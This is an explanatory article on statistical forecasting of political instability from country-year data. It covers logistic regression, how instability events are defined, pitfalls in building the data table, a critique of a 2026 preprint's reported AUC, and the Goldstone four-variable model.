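# Forecasting political instability from country-year data: models, predictors and validation

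## What a country-year forecast is

A country-year forecast of political instability is an estimate of the chance that a civil war, a coup, mass unrest or a breakdown of democracy will begin in a given country within the next year or the next few years. Forecasters make these estimates by applying statistical models to yearly records of countries' economies, institutions and past conflicts. Political scientists call each row of this data a country-year because it describes one country in one calendar year. Ghana in 1972 and Ghana in 1973, for example, are separate country-years.

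Country-year forecasters reason by comparison. They collect thousands of past country-years from all over the world, mark the ones followed by instability, and look for the countries today that most resemble those cases. A specialist on Ghana, by contrast, follows its newspapers and politicians.

### The data table

The three rows below are invented, but a real table has the same layout, with more columns and several thousand rows.

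| Country | Year *t* | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Factional politics (1 = yes) | Onset in year *t*+2 (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2011 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2010 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns hold the predictors, which are facts about the country in year *t*. The last column holds the outcome two years later. Country A has a 1 in its second row because a civil war began there in 2013.

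That 1 marks an onset, the year in which an episode of instability begins. If the war in Country A lasts until 2018, the years from 2014 on are continuation. Modellers usually leave years of ongoing conflict out of the table because continuation is easy to forecast. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since 1946 (*Conflict trends*, 2026), and a forecast that a country at war this year will be at war next year will usually be right. The political scientist Philip Schrodt, surveying large forecasting projects in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict* (2017), likewise argues that the hard part is predicting when conflicts start and stop.

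The horizon is the time between the data and the period forecast, here two years. A forecaster working in 2026 has full-year figures only up to 2025, and 2026 is already under way, so the nearest useful target is 2027. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) set up their models this way in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They call the result a one-year forecast, although two calendar years separate the figures from the outcome.

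The base rate is the share of country-years in which the event occurs. It is one in three in the toy table but far lower in real ones. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9%. Baillie and colleagues had 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017, or 2.0%. The figures agree partly because both teams used the same record of events, compiled by the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), a research group with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). A narrower or wider definition of instability would change the base rate. Someone who knew only that a country was not already in conflict would forecast roughly a 2% chance of instability beginning there in a given year.

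### From predictors to a probability

A model turns each row's predictors into a risk score, a number that is higher where an onset is more likely. Some scores are used only to rank countries. Others are probabilities, and logistic regression is the most common way to estimate them.

Suppose a forecaster simply multiplied each predictor by a weight and added up the results. The sum could come out at −3 or at 12, and neither is a probability. Logistic regression keeps the weighted sum and passes it through a curve that always lies between 0 and 1:

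*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the predictors, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their weights (the coefficients), *b*₀ is a constant that sets the general level of risk, and *p* is the probability of an onset. A computer fits the model by searching for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.

Take invented coefficients: −5 for the constant, 0.02 for each infant death per 1,000 births, and 1.5 for factional politics. For Country A in 2010,

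*z* = −5 + (0.02 × 80) + (1.5 × 1) = −1.9

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.9) = 1 / (1 + 6.69) ≈ 0.13

The risk score is 13%. The same sum for Country B gives *z* = −4.9 and a probability of about 0.7%.

Published studies often report a coefficient as an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 13% chance means odds of 0.15. A coefficient of 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, whatever the values of the other predictors. The probability rises by a smaller factor. Country A's risk is 13% with factional politics and would be 3.2% without it, which is about a fourfold increase. The two ratios are nearly equal when the risks are small, and the difference between them grows as the risks increase.

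Baillie and colleagues used a logistic regression with three predictors: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last episode of instability. They published no coefficients because they refit the model for every year in which they make a forecast. The estimated chance of instability within the next two years was 30% for the Central African Republic in 2002 (95% confidence interval 20% to 43%) and 10% for Côte d'Ivoire in 2000. A version of the model without predictors estimated 5% for both countries, so the predictors multiplied the estimated risk by six and by two, respectively. Instability followed in both countries within the two years. Neither outcome shows whether its score was right, because a 10% risk should come true one time in ten, and checking that requires a large set of forecasts.

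Other methods, such as models that combine many decision trees, replace the formula and keep the table.

### Training data, test data and overfitting

The rows used to fit a model are its training data. A model nearly always looks good on those rows, because the computer chose the coefficients to fit them. A fair test uses test data, which are rows that played no part in building the model. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, describe the danger of overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parts fits coincidences in the training data as well as the process that produced the data. If five of the countries that had coups in the 1970s also happened to export cocoa, a model with a column for cocoa will fit the 1970s better and may forecast the 1990s worse. Overfitting is more likely when events are rare, because with about a hundred onsets,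 a few coincidences can change a coefficient substantially. Baillie and colleagues chose their predictors using forecasts made from the years 1975 to 1999, then tested the models on forecasts from 2000 to 2015. They also suspect that several well-known earlier models, with five to ten predictors and often no separate test data, were overfitted. Their suspicion is reasonable, but establishing it would require testing those models on new years, not just counting their predictors.

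Political scientists were slow to adopt testing on separate data. In 2016, Cranmer and Desmarais searched the discipline's journals for articles published since 2005. They found 3,151 that mentioned logistic regression and 283 that mentioned out-of-sample tests or cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn.

### Who makes the forecasts, and for whom

Governments wanted these forecasts before most academics did. In 1994 US Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states collapse, and the CIA responded by setting up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers (Wilson Center, *ECSP Report 5*). The group defined state failure as the collapse of a central government's authority to impose order, as in civil wars, genocides and violent or disruptive changes of regime. It used demographic, economic, environmental and political indicators to compare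 states that had failed over the previous forty years with states that had avoided a crisis. Three clusters of variables stood out: quality of life, openness to international trade and the level of democracy. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) was the first independent scholarly evaluation of this work.

The task force later took the name Political Instability Task Force. According to Schrodt, it has had forecasting models in active use since about 2005. It gathered some 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to matter for prediction. Goldstone and colleagues, several of whom were members, published its best-known model, which has four predictors.

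Much of today's forecasting is public. The Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum publishes a yearly ranking of more than 160 countries by their risk of a new episode of mass killing. The project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes the list as a guide for governments and civil society groups and as "a starting point for discussion". The project defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing, within a year, of at least 1,000 civilians targeted as members of a group. It uses annual country data such as infant mortality, population, recent coup attempts and political repression, according to its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (the 2025–26 edition). The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 mentions the ranking among the indicators for choosing priority countries.

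Even the countries it ranks as high-risk usually have a low probability of a new mass killing. India ranked fourth of 168 countries in the December 2025 assessment, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, as The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reported.

Other systems have moved to shorter time steps. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which Uppsala University and PRIO run together, issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). ACLED, a non-profit organisation that records political violence, runs the CAST model, which forecasts up to six months ahead and has users in UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry.

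### Forecasting an event and explaining it

Goldstone and colleagues write that "prediction is not the same as explanation or hypothesis testing," and every predictor in this field should be read with that distinction in mind. A researcher who wants to explain civil war cares about a model's coefficients, because each one is supposed to measure the effect of a cause, while a forecaster wants to predict the outcome. Cranmer and Desmarais write that a forecasting model need not resemble any causal theory, provided it predicts well.

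Infant mortality is the standard example of a predictor that appears in many forecasting models but is not thought to cause rebellion directly. Baillie and colleagues think it probably stands in for how far people's basic needs are met, since it moves closely with life expectancy and national income. A vaccination campaign that halved infant deaths and changed nothing else would immediately lower a country's risk score, but the model cannot show whether it would lower the actual risk. In the same study's models, a country's risk also rises with the number of years it has been stable, other things being equal, but that is not a reason for a government to cut a stable period short.

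A variable can also help explain conflict without helping to forecast it. Mountainous terrain is a familiar variable in explanations of civil war and may well help rebels hide, but it doesn't change from year to year. Goldstone and colleagues found that it did not help identify which stable countries would become unstable two years later.

Forecasting still has some bearing on explanation. A theory that claims to have found the main cause of civil war ought to help predict civil wars, and Goldstone and colleagues found it "unsettling" that so many variables from the literature did not. Cranmer and Desmarais similarly found that many of the best-established variables for wars between states added little to accuracy on test data. Such failures count against a strong causal claim more than successful prediction counts for one, because a proxy can predict as well as the cause itself. Goldstone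 and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their conclusion that political institutions, their strongest predictor, may be easier for policy to change than income or terrain. That advice depends on a causal claim that their forecasting tests were not designed to support.

### Ranking countries and timing events

A dataset of several thousand country-years contains few onsets, which Goldstone and colleagues put at two or three a year for the whole world. The number of onsets limits how much a forecaster can learn from the data, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing about how civil wars begin from more stable years of Norway.

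Another difficulty is that the predictors change slowly. Income, infant mortality and type of government are structural predictors, meaning characteristics that shift over years or decades. They distinguish between countries much better than between years in the same country. In the invented table, Country A's two rows are nearly identical. The formula gives 13.0% for 2010 and 12.6% for 2011, and the onset followed the lower score. A reader of these scores would have had reason to worry about Country A rather than Country B, but no reason to expect war in 2013 rather than 2012.

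Goldstone and colleagues followed countries that entered the top tenth of estimated risk, and estimated that almost half would have an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten. That is impressive for a ranking. Spread evenly over the five years, though, the risk is roughly one in eight each year, so even for these countries, no onset is the more likely outcome in the next year.

Accuracy falls only slowly as the forecast horizon lengthens. The Goldstone model classified about 80% of its cases correctly with data from two years before the outcome, slightly more with data from one year before, and 75% with data from four years before. Schrodt sees the same slow decline across forecasting projects and infers that long-term structural conditions matter more than short-term triggers such as a disputed election or a price shock. This inference needs some care with country-year models,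 because data with one row per country per year and mostly slow-changing variables can hardly register a trigger. A model built on such data would show a slow decline whether or not triggers matter.

People who use forecasts often want the timing most. Corrado Scognamillo, who works in UNDP's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team finds three public models, including VIEWS and CAST, useful only once conflict is under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict, because the available data often miss what sets off a crisis. He suggests that growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it.

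## Choosing the event and building the data table

Before fitting a model, a forecaster has to decide which country-years get a 1 in the outcome column. Political instability has no natural cutoff, so research groups set their own, and their choice can make forecasting easy or hard.

The table below compares the main options. Goldstone and colleagues wrote the rule for PITF episodes. *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) explains the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) rule for armed conflict. The figure for democratic decline comes from *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019), and the number of countries in conflict comes from PRIO.

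| Outcome | Coding rule | How common |
|---|---|---|
| PITF instability episode | A civil war, adverse regime change or genocide begins | 1.9% of country-years, 1955–2003 |
| Armed conflict | At least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year (1,000 for a war) | 35 countries in 2025, or 18% of UN members |
| Coup | Plotters try to seize power, or succeed | Depends on whether failures count |
| Fall in democracy category | A country drops at least one step on a four-step scale | About 4% in any two years |
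| Social unrest | Protests or riots pass a size that the modeller sets | Depends on the size |
| Yearly deaths | None: the outcome is a count | A value for every country-year |
| WGI political stability | None: the outcome is a score | A value for every country-year |

### Wars, coups and lost democracies

The PITF record mixes quite different events. It includes civil wars that involve state forces and kill at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It also includes adverse regime changes, which are sudden collapses of central authority or turns to more radical or less democratic rule. Most of these are falls of six or more points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, which runs from autocracy to democracy. The Iranian revolution of 1979 and the break-up of Yugoslavia also count as adverse regime changes. The remaining events are genocides and politicides, which are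 attempts by a state to destroy a communal or political group.

These crises tend to occur together, since a regime change may set off a civil war and the war may lead to mass killing. Goldstone and colleagues therefore treated events in the same country as one episode, with a single onset, if they overlapped or came less than five years apart. Of their 141 episodes, 71 combined several kinds of event, 44 were adverse regime changes alone, and 25 were civil wars alone. A model fitted to this outcome is partly a model of how democracies collapse, so its scores are not estimates of the risk of civil war.

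UCDP's threshold is much lower. It counts a conflict when a government and an organised opponent fight over territory or over who governs, and the fighting between them kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. A single attack can be enough, as the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was. Pettersson gives the example that 30 deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but 30 deaths between November and February do not if neither calendar year reaches 25. If a government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in each fight, neither counts, because UCDP applies the threshold to each pair of opponents separately.

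It is harder to date the start of a conflict than to establish that it happened. The first battle deaths in the Eritrean war against Ethiopia came in September 1961, but UCDP did not record 25 battle deaths in one year until 1964. UCDP publishes both dates. A modeller who uses the later date will treat 1962 as a year of peace before an onset rather than a year of war.

UCDP also starts a new episode whenever a conflict resumes after an inactive year. Under this rule, a rebellion that kills 40 people in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the third has two episodes, and counting each as an onset would treat a lull in the fighting as the end of the conflict. The five-year rule in the PITF record avoids this, but it also leaves out genuine relapses.

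Anyone forecasting coups has to decide whether to count failed attempts. The chance of a successful coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the same predictor may affect the two differently. Counting all attempts gives the model more cases and a simpler outcome to predict. The PITF record contains only some coups. A bloodless military coup against a democracy counts as an adverse regime change, but a coup in which one general replaces another will usually change the Polity score too little to count. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* gives monthly forecasts for all breakdowns together and for four types separately.

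For democratic decline, Morgan and colleagues use data from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute, whose experts rate countries' political institutions. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* uses four categories: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy and liberal democracy. Any fall to a lower category from one year to the next counts as an event, including a fall from electoral to closed autocracy. This rule can register gradual declines, such as those Morgan and colleagues cite in Hungary and Poland. By contrast, PITF's six-point rule would miss a country that lost one Polity point a year for a decade. But the category rule can count a trivial change as an event if a country is just above a boundary, and it misses even a large decline within a category.

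V-Dem has also forecast changes in six narrower areas of politics, such as elections and freedom of association. In these forecasts, an event is a yearly change in an index beyond a threshold, which the researchers derived from the data separately for each area.

### Unrest and deaths

Social unrest has the least settled definition. UCDP's conflict data leave out much of it, including spontaneous riots, because an opponent must be a named, organised group. News reports are the obvious alternative. The Machine Learning for Peace project gathers articles from more than 300 outlets in 63 developing countries and tracks 20 kinds of event that affect civic life, according to PDRI-DevLab's *Forecasting DOS Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data* (2024). A forecaster still has to decide how large or how numerous protests must be for a year to count as one of unrest. Depending on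 that threshold, the base rate can take almost any value, so a score for forecasting "unrest" means little unless the threshold is reported.

A forecast of yearly deaths needs no threshold, but the forecaster must decide which deaths to count. UCDP separates fighting that involves a state, fighting between other groups such as drug cartels, and one-sided violence, in which an armed group or government kills civilians. Deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, and PRIO attributes the increase to Sudan. Gunnarsson reported in *UCDP* (2026) that the 2025 level was the highest since 1994. Fighting between non-state groups killed about 14,500 people in 2025, the fewest since 2013. A data table limited to battle deaths would have left out the massacre in El Fasher. Most of the more than 255,000 deaths in 2025 were in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, so a model's average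 error on death counts may depend on a handful of countries.

### How the World Bank builds its stability score

Political Stability is one of the six Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which the World Bank publishes for more than 200 economies. It measures perceptions of how secure a government is and how likely people are to challenge it by violent or unconstitutional means. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the indicator combines the judgements of others; the World Bank collects no new data for it.

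The six indicators together draw on 35 sources. The World Bank's *Political Stability (PV)* lists 14 of them as sources for the latest Political Stability scores. These include the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings of armed conflict and social unrest, S&P Global's ratings of civil war and terrorism, and a survey of firms on whether political instability is an obstacle to business.

The World Bank first puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. It then averages the relevant questions within each source, so that a source with ten questions counts no more than a source with one. The last step is a statistical model in which each source gives a noisy reading of a country's true level of stability:

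*y* = *α* + *β*(*g* + *ε*)

Here *y* is the source's rating, *g* is the true level and *ε* is the source's error. The constants *α* and *β* convert between the source's scale and the common one, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Sources with smaller errors get more weight. If *σ*ₖ² is the variance of source *k*'s error, its weight is

*w*ₖ = (1/*σ*ₖ²) / (1 + Σ 1/*σ*ⱼ²)

where the sum covers all the sources available for that country.

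Suppose an invented country has two sources, with error variances of 0.5 and 1. The denominator is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. If both sources' ratings are −2 on the common scale and the global average is zero, the country's score is −1.5. The remaining quarter of the weight goes to the global average, which pulls countries with few or poor sources towards the middle. The standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5, and the 90% range is −2.32 to −0.68.

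Real countries usually have more sources and narrower ranges, but the ranges are still wide. In 2024, only 55% of country pairs had statistically different Political Stability scores, the lowest share for any of the six indicators. Small yearly changes may therefore be noise, which makes forecast error on the score harder to measure.

In December 2025 the World Bank revised the method and recalculated every score back to 1996. It removed the indicators for international tensions, external conflict and interstate war from Political Stability, on the grounds that such conflicts often lie outside a government's control. The score therefore no longer has a separate indicator for the risk of invasion by a neighbour, even for past years that originally had one. The World Bank also dropped a rule that had fixed the global average at zero every year. Under that rule, if every country had become less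 stable by the same amount, no score would have changed.

Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between scores with and without the political indicators they removed, so most countries' relative positions moved little, though a few of the 200 economies could still have changed substantially. The change in how the World Bank estimates the model's constants is a bigger problem for forecasters. It used to estimate them separately for each year, and now it estimates them once from all the data for 1996 to 2024. The 2005 score in the current file therefore depends slightly on ratings from 2024 and is not the number a forecaster could have downloaded in 2006. Joining an old file to a new one would be worse, because a change of method would then look like a change in the country.

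### How the choice sets the difficulty

The largest difference is between onset and continuing conflict, which is easier to forecast. Country-years with an active conflict were about nine times as common in 2025 as country-years with the onset of a PITF episode were in the earlier data. The two thresholds differ, but most of the gap comes from wars that last for years. Similarly, PDRI-DevLab chose to forecast new US State Department travel advisories because forecasting that an existing one will continue is much less useful.

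The length of the forecast window also affects the event rate. Morgan and colleagues' 4% covers two years, so their outcome is about as rare as the PITF's. With a 2% risk each year, the chance of at least one event in two years is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. A two-year window still makes the task easier in one way, because the model doesn't have to predict the exact year. It also inflates the count of events. If every row covers the next two years, an onset in 2013 is coded as 1 in the rows for both 2011 and 2012, so one event produces two positive cases.

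Researchers also leave out some rows. Goldstone and colleagues included only countries with more than 500,000 people. They also excluded 24 of the 141 episodes because reliable data from two years earlier were missing, mostly in newly independent states or at the start of the period. They checked some of these cases separately and found no significant difference in the results.

Goldstone and colleagues used a country-year as a stable comparison only if the country had been stable for at least two years before it and stayed stable for four years after. For an onset in 1969, the comparison countries had to be free of instability from 1965 to 1971, and the data came from 1967. The rule was meant to exclude countries that were about to enter a crisis or had just left one. It gives a clean comparison between stable and unstable countries, but nobody could have drawn up the list in 1967, because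 the rule depends on later events. A forecaster has to score the doubtful cases as well as the clear ones.

Some exclusions are harmless because a forecaster can apply them in advance. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Predicting Electoral Violence* (2023) covers only countries with an election scheduled in the forecast year, and its forecasts extend two calendar years past the latest data. Election dates are usually public when the forecasts are made, but a snap election called afterward would have no forecast.

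### Joining the sources

Most of the economic columns in a typical table come from the World Bank's *World Development Indicators*, a database with about 1,600 series for almost 220 economies. V-Dem or Polity supplies the institutional columns, and UCDP or ACLED supplies the data on violence. Joining these sources requires some judgment.

The sources identify countries differently. UCDP uses the numerical codes of the political scientists Gleditsch and Ward, while the World Bank uses letters, such as BRA for Brazil. The World Bank also has codes for groups of countries, which can be used in a query wherever a country code can. *Aggregate API Queries* gives the example of LCN, which returns the GDP of Latin America and the Caribbean. If a modeller downloads everything without filtering out these groups, the table will have rows for whole regions among the rows for countries.

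UCDP's location column names the governments involved in a conflict, and Pettersson warns users not to treat it as the conflict's geographic location. For a war between states, the column lists all the main parties, so a modeller who did so would place the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the United States as well as in Iraq.

An empty cell can mean either that no event occurred or that no one collected the data. UCDP covers the whole world but lists only years with conflict, so the modeller can reasonably fill in zeros for all other country-years. Doing the same with Machine Learning for Peace would be an error for countries outside the 63 it covers, because the project does not track events there.

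### Late, revised and missing data

Yearly data arrive well after the year ends. UCDP took the extract for its current event dataset on 30 March 2026 (Högbladh 2026, *UCDP GED Codebook version 26.1*), and Uppsala University announced the 2025 figures on 9 June. The WGI take longer. The World Bank has usually released them in October, and the 2024 scores came out only in December 2025. A model that uses one year's WGI scores to predict the next year's events may do well on historical data, but nobody could have run it for 2026 in January 2026, because the 2025 scores did not exist. Lagging each predictor by its real delay when building the table fixes this. It lowers accuracy somewhat, but a forecaster could achieve the resulting figure.

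Recorded outcomes also change afterwards. PITF dates a civil war from the first year with 100 deaths but requires 1,000 in total. A conflict that kills 150 people this year may therefore be added as an onset for this year only when its total passes 1,000, perhaps years from now. Goldstone and colleagues counted 17 onsets from 1995 to 2003, and an update that added one more year raised the number to 21. At two or three onsets a year, the extra year may explain some of the increase but probably not all of it. UCDP asks users to cite the version number of its data, which lets others rebuild the same table. A stricter test would use the files as they stood on the date of each forecast.

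Missing values are the other large problem, and they are rarely random. Governments fighting for survival tend to stop publishing statistics, so the gaps are concentrated in the countries that matter most. Dropping every incomplete row is simple, but it can discard too many of the onsets, and the whole dataset has only about a hundred.

The usual alternative is to fill the gaps. Suppose a country reports 80 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2008, 70 in 2012 and nothing in between. Carrying the last value forward gives 80 for 2010. Drawing a straight line between the two reports gives 75, which is probably closer to the truth, but this is a form of leakage because no forecaster had the 2012 figure in 2010. A third method is to estimate the missing value from the country's other columns, such as income. A modeller can also add a column that marks which values were missing, since a gap may itself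 be a warning sign.

The World Bank fills gaps in the WGI by carrying forward the last result of any survey that runs only every few years. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect by leaving the gaps empty. The scores barely changed, with correlations above 0.99, although those of a few countries with very few sources moved more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying results forward may smooth out changes from year to year, which would make a sudden deterioration harder for a forecaster to detect.

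States that appear or dissolve leave gaps in the data. The PITF record lists an onset in 1991 for both the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia because their breakups were contested, but none for Czechoslovakia, which divided peacefully in 1993. Successor states begin with no history, so a model with a two-year lag can't score them for their first two years, which may be among the most dangerous. Using the parent state's figures would fill the missing cells, but Soviet averages describe Tajikistan poorly.

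### A 2026 preprint with an AUC of 0.95

The March 2026 preprint *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* shows how much depends on these decisions. It combines data from ACLED, the World Bank, V-Dem and GDELT (a database of events taken from news reports) for 2000 to 2023. The table has 5,830 country-years from 265 "countries and territories", and 662 of those country-years (11.36%) contain an instability event. The best of five models reached a very high AUC of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-event case, and 0.5 is chance.

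The abstract doesn't define an instability event or specify whether continuing conflicts count. The table works out to exactly 22 rows per unit, so there were about 30 events a year. That is about ten times the yearly number of PITF onsets but close to the number of countries in conflict in 2025, so it looks much more like a count of countries in conflict than of new crises. A milder event, such as a year with many protests, could produce the same number, though.

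If continuing conflicts count as events, the AUC could be high even if the model predicts onsets poorly. Suppose that 27 of the 30 yearly events were continuing conflicts and 3 were onsets. A model that ranked every continuing conflict above every peaceful country, but ranked onsets no better than chance, would have an AUC of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. The split of 27 and 3 is invented, and the preprint's model may be far better than chance at predicting onsets. Checking this would require a separate score for onsets, because the overall AUC combines them with continuing conflicts.

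The count of 265 units is also strange. The United Nations has 193 members, and the World Bank lists almost 220 economies, including many territories. The World Bank's database also has more than 45 country groups, which brings the total to about 265. This match suggests that the table may include regional totals, but does not prove it, and the abstract does not list the units.

Including rows for regions as well as countries would be a serious flaw in the data, but it would probably not explain an overall AUC of 0.95. The definition of the event matters far more. If 48 of the units were regions with no events, they would add 1,056 rows that are easy to classify, about a fifth of all the rows without an event. Even if the model ranked all of them below every row with an event, the AUC among actual countries would still be about 0.94.

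The table has 22 rows for every unit, so it probably includes rows for states that did not yet exist, such as South Sudan before its independence in 2011. V-Dem data are available for only 177 economies in the WGI, which would leave about a third of the 265 units without them. Those missing values must have been filled in or handled by models that tolerate blanks, but the abstract mentions neither.

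The preprint also does not describe how its data were divided for training and testing. It lists "governance indicators" among the important predictors but does not name them. If the WGI political stability score is one of them, the model's inputs include expert ratings of armed conflict and unrest, and using the score from the same year as the event would come close to predicting conflict from a report of it.

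The abstract also gives a warning time of 6 to 12 months. Data with one row per year don't show whether an event happened in January or December, and some of the World Bank's figures are published nearly a year late. A warning of that length would need predictors that were already public when the forecast was made, and a test that used only data published by then.

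## A four-variable model worked through

Goldstone and colleagues built their forecasting model from a small part of the available data. They compared 117 onsets of instability with 351 country-years in which a country stayed stable. Epidemiologists use the same design, called a case-control study, for rare diseases. They compare people who have the disease (the cases) with a selection of people who do not (the controls).

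Leaving out most of the stable years reduces the precision of the estimates less than one might expect. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng 2001) shows that a row's contribution to the precision of a logistic regression depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability of the event. For rows with the same predictor values, this quantity is 0.16 at a 20% risk and about 0.01 at a 1% risk. Events mostly occur where the estimated risk is higher, so an onset usually adds more information than a stable year. King and Zeng advise researchers to collect every event they can and seldom more than two to five times as many non-events. The PITF team used three times as many.

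### Matching onsets with stable countries

For each onset, the team drew three controls at random from the same region and year, then recorded the predictors for all four countries as they stood two years earlier. Without this matching, too many controls would have come from Europe and North America, and the model might have captured little more than the fact that those regions are calmer than Africa. But matching also prevents the model from using differences between regions or periods, even where they would help a forecaster.

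The team fitted the model by conditional logistic regression, which compares each onset only with its own controls. In a group of one onset and three controls, the model gives the correct country the probability

*P* = e^(*z*₁) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + e^(*z*₃) + e^(*z*₄))

where *z*₁ is the weighted sum of predictors for the country that had the onset, and the other three sums belong to the controls. The formula needs no constant, because a constant would multiply all four terms by the same amount and cancel out. The effects of region and year cancel for the same reason.

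Suppose that four countries differ only in their type of government, and that e^*z* for each is the model's published odds ratio for that type: 36.9 for the country with the onset and 6.4, 2.7 and 1 for the others. The model's probability for the correct country is 36.9/47.0, or 79%, compared with 25% for a random guess. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the actual onsets most probable across all the groups.

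The team repeated the exercise with three separate draws of controls and got nearly identical coefficients each time, so the results do not depend on which stable countries were drawn. But all three samples contain the same 117 onsets, and the repetition therefore does not test whether coincidences among those onsets affected the results.

To be included in the model, a variable had to be statistically significant and make the model noticeably better at separating onsets from controls. A partial list of rejected variables has 38 entries, including economic growth, inflation and the share of young people in the population.

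### The predictors and the five types of government

The model uses the logarithm of a country's infant mortality relative to the world average for that year, so a country does not look safer merely because infant deaths have fallen everywhere. The neighbourhood variable is 1 if at least four bordering states have major civil or ethnic conflicts. The discrimination variable is 1 if the Minorities at Risk project, which tracks the treatment of minority groups, records a high level of political or economic discrimination by the state against any group.

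The fourth predictor, type of government, contributes most to the model's forecasts. Earlier studies often divided the Polity scale into autocracies, democracies and a middle group, the anocracies. Countries can score in the middle for quite different reasons, so Goldstone and colleagues used two of the scale's components instead. One records how the chief executive takes office, and the other how openly political groups can compete. *p5_reg_cat* (2023), a function in the R programming language, turns their diagram into exact rules, which are given below with Polity's codes in brackets.

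| Type of government | Chief executive | Political competition |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | Not elected (1–5) | Repressed or unregulated (0–1) |
| Partial autocracy | Not elected (1–5) | Anything freer than repressed (2–5) |
| Partial autocracy | Elected, at least in part (6–8) | Repressed or unregulated (0–1) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Elected, at least in part (6–8) | Factional (3) |
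| Partial democracy without factionalism | Elected, at least in part (6–8) | Suppressed (2), transitional (4), or competitive (5) with restricted elections |
| Full democracy | Fully competitive election (8) | Competitive (5) |

The team's examples include North Korea and Saudi Arabia as full autocracies, Jordan and Singapore as partial autocracies, and Costa Rica and Mongolia as full democracies. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* applies the less familiar category, factionalism, where parochial or ethnic factions regularly compete for influence to favour their own members at the expense of common interests. Goldstone and colleagues describe it as winner-take-all politics, often with mass confrontations or manipulated elections, and give Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples.

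The next table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The team fitted the model to all onsets, then separately to episodes that began with a civil war and to those that began with an adverse regime change. Full autocracy is the reference category for type of government. The odds ratios for infant mortality compare a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.

| Predictor | All onsets (117) | Civil wars (65) | Adverse regime changes (49) |
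|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16) | 7.0 (2.1–24) | 17 (3.2–94) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 28.5 (6.9–118) | 157 (21–1,164) |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–18) | 2.7 (0.6–12) | 13 (2.2–80) |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7–10) | 1.7 (0.3–10) | 3.5 (0.4–30) |
| Infant mortality | 6.6 (2.9–15) | 4.2 (1.8–9.6) | 4.6 (1.3–16) |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22 (3.4–142) | 17 (3.4–83) | 1.1 (0.1–20) |
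| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 (1.6–6.6) | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) |

An odds ratio of 37 is very large for political science. The data establish that partial democracies with factionalism are much riskier than full autocracies, but the interval is too wide to establish how much riskier. If a full autocracy had a 0.5% chance of an onset, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have a chance of about 16%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 6% and 34%. That range matters in practice, because a government might reasonably ignore a 6% risk but send a mediator for a 34% one.

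The model's forecast also depends heavily on one judgement by Polity's coders. "Factional" and "transitional" are adjacent codes, and recoding an elected government from transitional to factional multiplies its predicted odds of instability by about six.

The evidence for the neighbourhood variable is thin, since only 11 of the 117 onsets occurred in countries with conflict in four or more neighbours. The team also tried other thresholds and kept this one because it gave the most accurate model, which makes it more likely that the estimate of 22 is partly due to chance. A country with fewer than four neighbours can never score 1, even if all of them are at war. In 2003, 83 of the 160 countries with more than 500,000 people had fewer than four neighbours.

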